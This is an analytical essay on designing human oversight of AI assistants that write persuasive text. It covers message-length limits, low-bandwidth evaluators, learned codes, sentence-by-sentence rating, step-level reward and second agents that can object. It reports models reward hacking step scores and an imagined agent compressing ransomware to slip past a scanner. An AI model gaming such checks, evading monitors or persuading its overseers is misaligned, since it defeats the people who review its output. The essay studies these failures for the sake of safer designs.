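| A ten-word message | 60 | 10^18 |
| A 200-word message | 1,200 | 10^361 |

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano guesses how large a set of possible messages can be before it contains an attack, which he defines as a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating honestly. One person writing a test message every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. Testers deliberately looking for weaknesses would find attacks perhaps 10 to 1,000 times as often as random messages would, so a team could check whether 100 million random messages contain an attack. Christiano felt fairly safe relying on 10^8 inputs and unsafe with 10^30, and didn't know where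 in between the attacks would start. These are intuitions about a careful person who knows the risks, and he did not carry out this testing.

A ten-word message falls inside the range where Christiano was unsure, 10^8 to 10^30 possible messages. This is a rough estimate, since the lowest and highest figures for the entropy of English give 7 × 10^10 and 10^32 possible ten-word messages. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (William Saunders, 2018) calculates that Christiano's range corresponds to 10 to 38 words of typical English, which assumes less than half as much information per word as the table does. On the table's figures, the range is 4 to 17 words. It may start below four words, because short messages probably carry more information per character than long ones, with less earlier text to predict from.

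A cap that meets Christiano's safer figure leaves room for a four-word message such as "Invite bids from rivals", so the assistant is doing little more than choosing from a large menu. A ten-word cap leaves room for some pressure, such as "Renewal deadline is today; sign or lose our current rate", but not for an honest assistant to mention the cancellation fee. Shortening a text also weakens it less than one might expect. In Hackenburg's experiment with debaters, the AI kept most of its effect even with much shorter replies.

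Testing gives only limited reassurance about ten-word messages. If a test of 10^8 random messages found no attacks, the rate of attacks would probably be below 3 in 10^8. An assistant that sent the best of ten drafts from the same source would then send an attack at most 3 times in 10 million. But at that rate, 10^18 messages could still include up to 30 billion attacks, and an assistant trained for a long time on the manager's ratings might learn to write them.

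### Evaluators who see only small pieces

A designer can also limit which messages each evaluator sees. Saunders distinguishes two kinds of evaluator in Christiano's iterated amplification, where a person gets help from many copies of an AI assistant. A *high-bandwidth overseer* spends between 15 minutes and a day reading an input. A *low-bandwidth overseer* accepts only inputs from a limited set and passes everything else on to other copies without reading it.

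With low-bandwidth evaluation, nobody would read the assistant's whole recommendation. One copy might find the sentence about price, another might extract the figure, and a third might answer "Is 4.10 less than 4.60?" This is meant to stop an attack from spreading. If a copy reads an argument that turns it against the others, it can pass the argument on, and the risk of this happening to at least one copy grows with the number of copies.

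The pieces have to be simpler than the question they came from. Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely a person is to ask it when picking questions at random, and assumes that half the time this person picks a part of some other question. If every question has 16 parts, each part has at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the questions that contain it. So a part is simpler than its source if at least 32 or so equally likely questions share it, which means it leaves out about five bits of the original. "Is 4.10 less than 4.60?" easily passes this test because it could come from thousands of different questions.

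Some skills are lost when work is split into small pieces. Wei Dai, a researcher who has often criticized Christiano's proposals, gave the example of translation. People translating a French sentence use a skill that they can't break into steps, and they need to see the sentence to use it. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse, and that after enough splitting the system might know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He hoped that the system could learn to use outside help safely. A manager with 20 years' experience of delivery firms might also sense that something is wrong with a whole letter, even if no ten-word piece of it would seem suspicious.

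Saunders points out that a table of a low-bandwidth overseer's answers to every allowed input could replace the overseer. Anyone who doubts that repeated lookups in such a table could do a task should therefore also doubt that low-bandwidth evaluation can do it. Working this out made him more nervous about Christiano's approach. Christiano later noted that the splitting procedure could not provide this protection on its own. He had already conceded that handling words one by one doesn't help against a bad argument that people find compelling, because someone eventually has to evaluate the argument.

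### Codes in place of text

Christiano has also considered letting agents use codes that people can't read. He wanted to keep approval-directed agents competitive, since an agent that must keep all its notes in plain English will fall behind one that can store them more densely. In his proposal, an encoder network turns an image, for example, into a short code, and a decoder network turns the code back into an image. The evaluator compares this image with the original, and training uses the evaluator's judgments to improve both networks while limiting the length of the code. To train an agent that edits codes, such as one that changes a summer scene to winter, the evaluator compares the decoded images before and after the edit.

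Denser codes can build on simpler ones. Suppose the simplest units are snippets of English that take five seconds to read, and a message can combine 1,000 of them. One symbol in a denser code can stand for such a message, and one symbol in a still denser code can stand for 1,000 of those symbols. Fully unpacked, that last symbol could contain a million snippets, which would take about 58 days of non-stop reading. The evaluator would have to rely on earlier agents to read it. Christiano said it was completely unclear whether the proposal was realistic.

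A code could also limit the length of the assistant's output, though Christiano didn't design it for that. Suppose the assistant outputs 27 bits, and a decoder written by the designers turns each possible code into a plain sentence. The manager would then see only about 10^8 different messages, in wording the assistant did not choose. This protection disappears if the decoder learns from the manager's ratings, as it does in Christiano's version. If the manager likes confident messages, the decoder will learn to write them whatever the code contains.

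Another weakness of comparing the decoded text with the original is that the encoder learns to drop details the evaluator doesn't expect to need. For example, a manager who has forgotten about the cancellation fee won't notice that it is missing.

### Rating a message piece by piece

If a 200-word recommendation is too much to judge at once, the manager could rate each sentence or word as the assistant writes it. At six bits a word, each word is a choice among the equivalent of only 64 options. But 200 such choices still allow 64^200 different messages, the same 10^361 as before.

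Fragments are also hard to rate. If the assistant has written "The new firm is cheaper, but", the word "but" might introduce the cancellation fee or a trivial objection that the letter will brush aside. To rate the word, the manager has to imagine the rest of the letter. They can imagine finishing it themselves, which teaches the assistant to write as they do, or imagine how the assistant would finish it, which means predicting the persuasion they hoped to avoid, as in Ngo's example of the novel full of propaganda.

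Smaller pieces also allow more selection for the same number of ratings, as daily messages did compared with whole months. With 800 ratings, choosing among complete letters gives at most 5.7 nats of selection, while choosing among four candidates for each of the 200 words gives up to 127 nats.

A letter can mislead without containing a misleading sentence. The assistant could write that the new firm charges 8% less per parcel and offers a rebate, and that the present firm was late 14 times last year. All of this might be true and earn good ratings, even if the new firm was late 40 times with a similar customer. The letter leaves that out, but the manager has no sentence to mark down for the omission.

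In his 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that if an evaluator's judgments are coherent, highly rated steps will add up to behaviour the evaluator approves of. He counts it as an advantage that a system made of approved parts may make decisions too subtle for the evaluator to understand. That is an advantage in a chess program, but a subtle overall effect in a letter to the manager might be exactly what the manager would object to.

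ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, faces a related difficulty in trying to predict rare failures of neural networks from their internal structure. One of its researchers explains that checking a network one neuron at a time would not reveal deception, because deception comes from how the parts interact. For such a check to work, the parts have to be simple and also unable to "conspire". The sentences of a letter can conspire, because one assistant writes them all. Training each sentence only on its own rating would remove the reward for coordinating them, but a model trained on millions of sales letters has already learned how their sentences work together.

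### Scores for each step of reasoning

Most of the evidence on scoring text in pieces comes from mathematics, where a model writes out its reasoning line by line. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and others at DeepMind compared feedback on each step, called *process supervision*, with feedback on the final answer alone. On school word problems, the two methods produced similar numbers of right answers, but feedback on each step led to fewer mistakes in the reasoning behind those answers. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and others at OpenAI trained a reward model on about 800,000 human labels for single steps. When this model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, it chose a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers.

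In that test, scoring small pieces made the evaluator more reliable under heavy search. However, people can usually tell whether a line of algebra follows from the lines before it without knowing what comes next, which isn't true of a sentence in a letter.

Step-level scores have since spread well beyond mathematics. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks. A single score at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers increasingly score individual steps. The survey warns that step scores used in training and testing may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If they do, an agent that learned to exploit those assumptions in training would also do well on the test.

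Models do exploit step scores when they train on them. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that step-level reward models were good at choosing among finished answers, but that using them in large-scale training inevitably led to reward hacking. It also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. In MONA's programming experiment, the ordinarily trained model wrote trivial test cases that earned good step scores because each one was correct.

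The way designers combine step scores can create its own loophole. Suppose a reward model gives every step of a solution 0.9 out of 1. If the designers add the scores, a ten-step solution gets 9 and a one-step solution gets 0.9, so the model being trained gains by padding its reasoning with obvious statements. If they multiply the scores, the ten-step solution gets 0.35, so the model gains by cramming everything into one step. Giving each step credit only for its own score, as MONA does, removes the reward for adding steps. A step that only restates the question will still score well unless the evaluator judges usefulness as well as correctness.

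Many researchers avoid the cost of human labels by generating step scores automatically. In one method, a model completes a solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such methods from MONA because the scores depend on results.

Step-by-step checks can also teach an agent to evade detection. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that makes money by sending ransomware, which a scanner detects. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, the agent would have no reason to learn this, since compressing the code would not look more useful to the evaluator.

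### A second agent that can object

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano limits a second agent, B, to a yes-or-no choice. The main agent, A, can still propose any action, including a 200-word letter. The system carries out 99% of A's proposals immediately and asks B whether to challenge each of the remaining 1%. If B doesn't challenge a proposal, the system carries it out and B scores 0. If B challenges it, a human operator scores A for the proposal and B for whether the challenge was appropriate, each as 1 or −1. The system then drops the proposal and asks A for a new one.

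B doesn't write, so it can't persuade the manager. But the scoring gives B a reason to challenge only when it thinks the manager is more likely than not to agree. If the chance of agreement is p, a challenge earns p − (1 − p) on average, which is more than 0 only if p is above one half. If a letter is so persuasive that the manager would probably side with A, B does best to stay silent, and the letter goes out. The scheme therefore catches only the faults that the manager can learn to see.

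Christiano therefore considers it critical that the operator call on more agents of the same kind to find faults and weigh them. Those agents explain themselves in words, so their help reintroduces free text. An earlier version passed everything through a slightly less intelligent filter before the operator saw it. Christiano removed the filter after realizing that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, and remarked that this might be a bad omen.

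An assistant that sends 20 messages a month would have one checked about every five months. That may be enough for training, but a harmful message has a 99% chance of going out unchecked. Christiano acknowledged that operators can learn from failures only if they can tolerate a few. He also distinguished deception, which another agent can rebut, from threats or attacks on the operator's computer, which may win approval before anyone can object. He was unsure how well the scheme would resist such attacks from agents much more intelligent than their users.

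*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) combines an opponent with a limit on message length. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person then judges which gave the most true and useful information. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of trying a version with pictures. One player says the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports that with a claim about two lines that meet at an angle. The players continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily.

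In the office, a dispute over whether the new firm is cheaper could narrow down to one figure on one invoice, but the manager could not look up anything to settle whether the staff would get on with its drivers.

### How large a step should be

A designer who rates text in pieces must decide how large to make them. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the evaluator can judge accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than a step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Many tasks have a natural step, such as one request to a website, but the designer may need to shrink it. A weak agent can safely take long steps, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that the limit on step size may be tight for a strongly superhuman agent, and nobody knows how tight it would be.

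The ten buttons meet both demands easily. The manager understands every label and can remove any button that could ruin the company. With text, the demands pull in opposite directions:

| What the manager rates | Can the manager judge it? | What it could do in one step |
|---|---|---|
| One word | Rarely, because its value depends on the rest | Very little |
| One sentence | Its truth, often, but not what it leaves out | Hurry the manager into signing |
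| A 200-word letter | The figures, with last year's invoices to hand | Shift the manager's opinion by several points |
| A 100-page analysis | Only with weeks of work | Mislead the manager about every firm at once |

The two demands can leave no usable size. Suppose the manager needs at least 100 words to judge a proposal, because anything shorter omits the price, the record of late deliveries or the cancellation fee. Suppose also that a letter's persuasive effect is proportional to its length and reaches 6 points out of 100 at 200 words, roughly what Hackenburg's teams measured for single messages. If the manager can tolerate an undeserved shift of 4 points, the letter can be between 100 and 133 words long. If the manager can tolerate only 2 points, the limit is 67 words, which is too short to judge.

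A better persuader closes the gap even for the more tolerant manager. The earlier estimate for an assistant that always knew which of ten drafts would persuade most was about 11 points for a 200-word letter. If the effect were proportional to length, a 4-point limit would allow only about 73 words. It surely isn't proportional, and a short, urgent message may do more than its length suggests.

The manager can let the assistant send its full 200 words again by lowering the stakes. If approval commits the office to a trial of 100 parcels instead of a three-year contract, a shift of 6 points may be tolerable. The manager would then need to count the trials, since enough of them with the same firm could tie the office to it as firmly as a contract.
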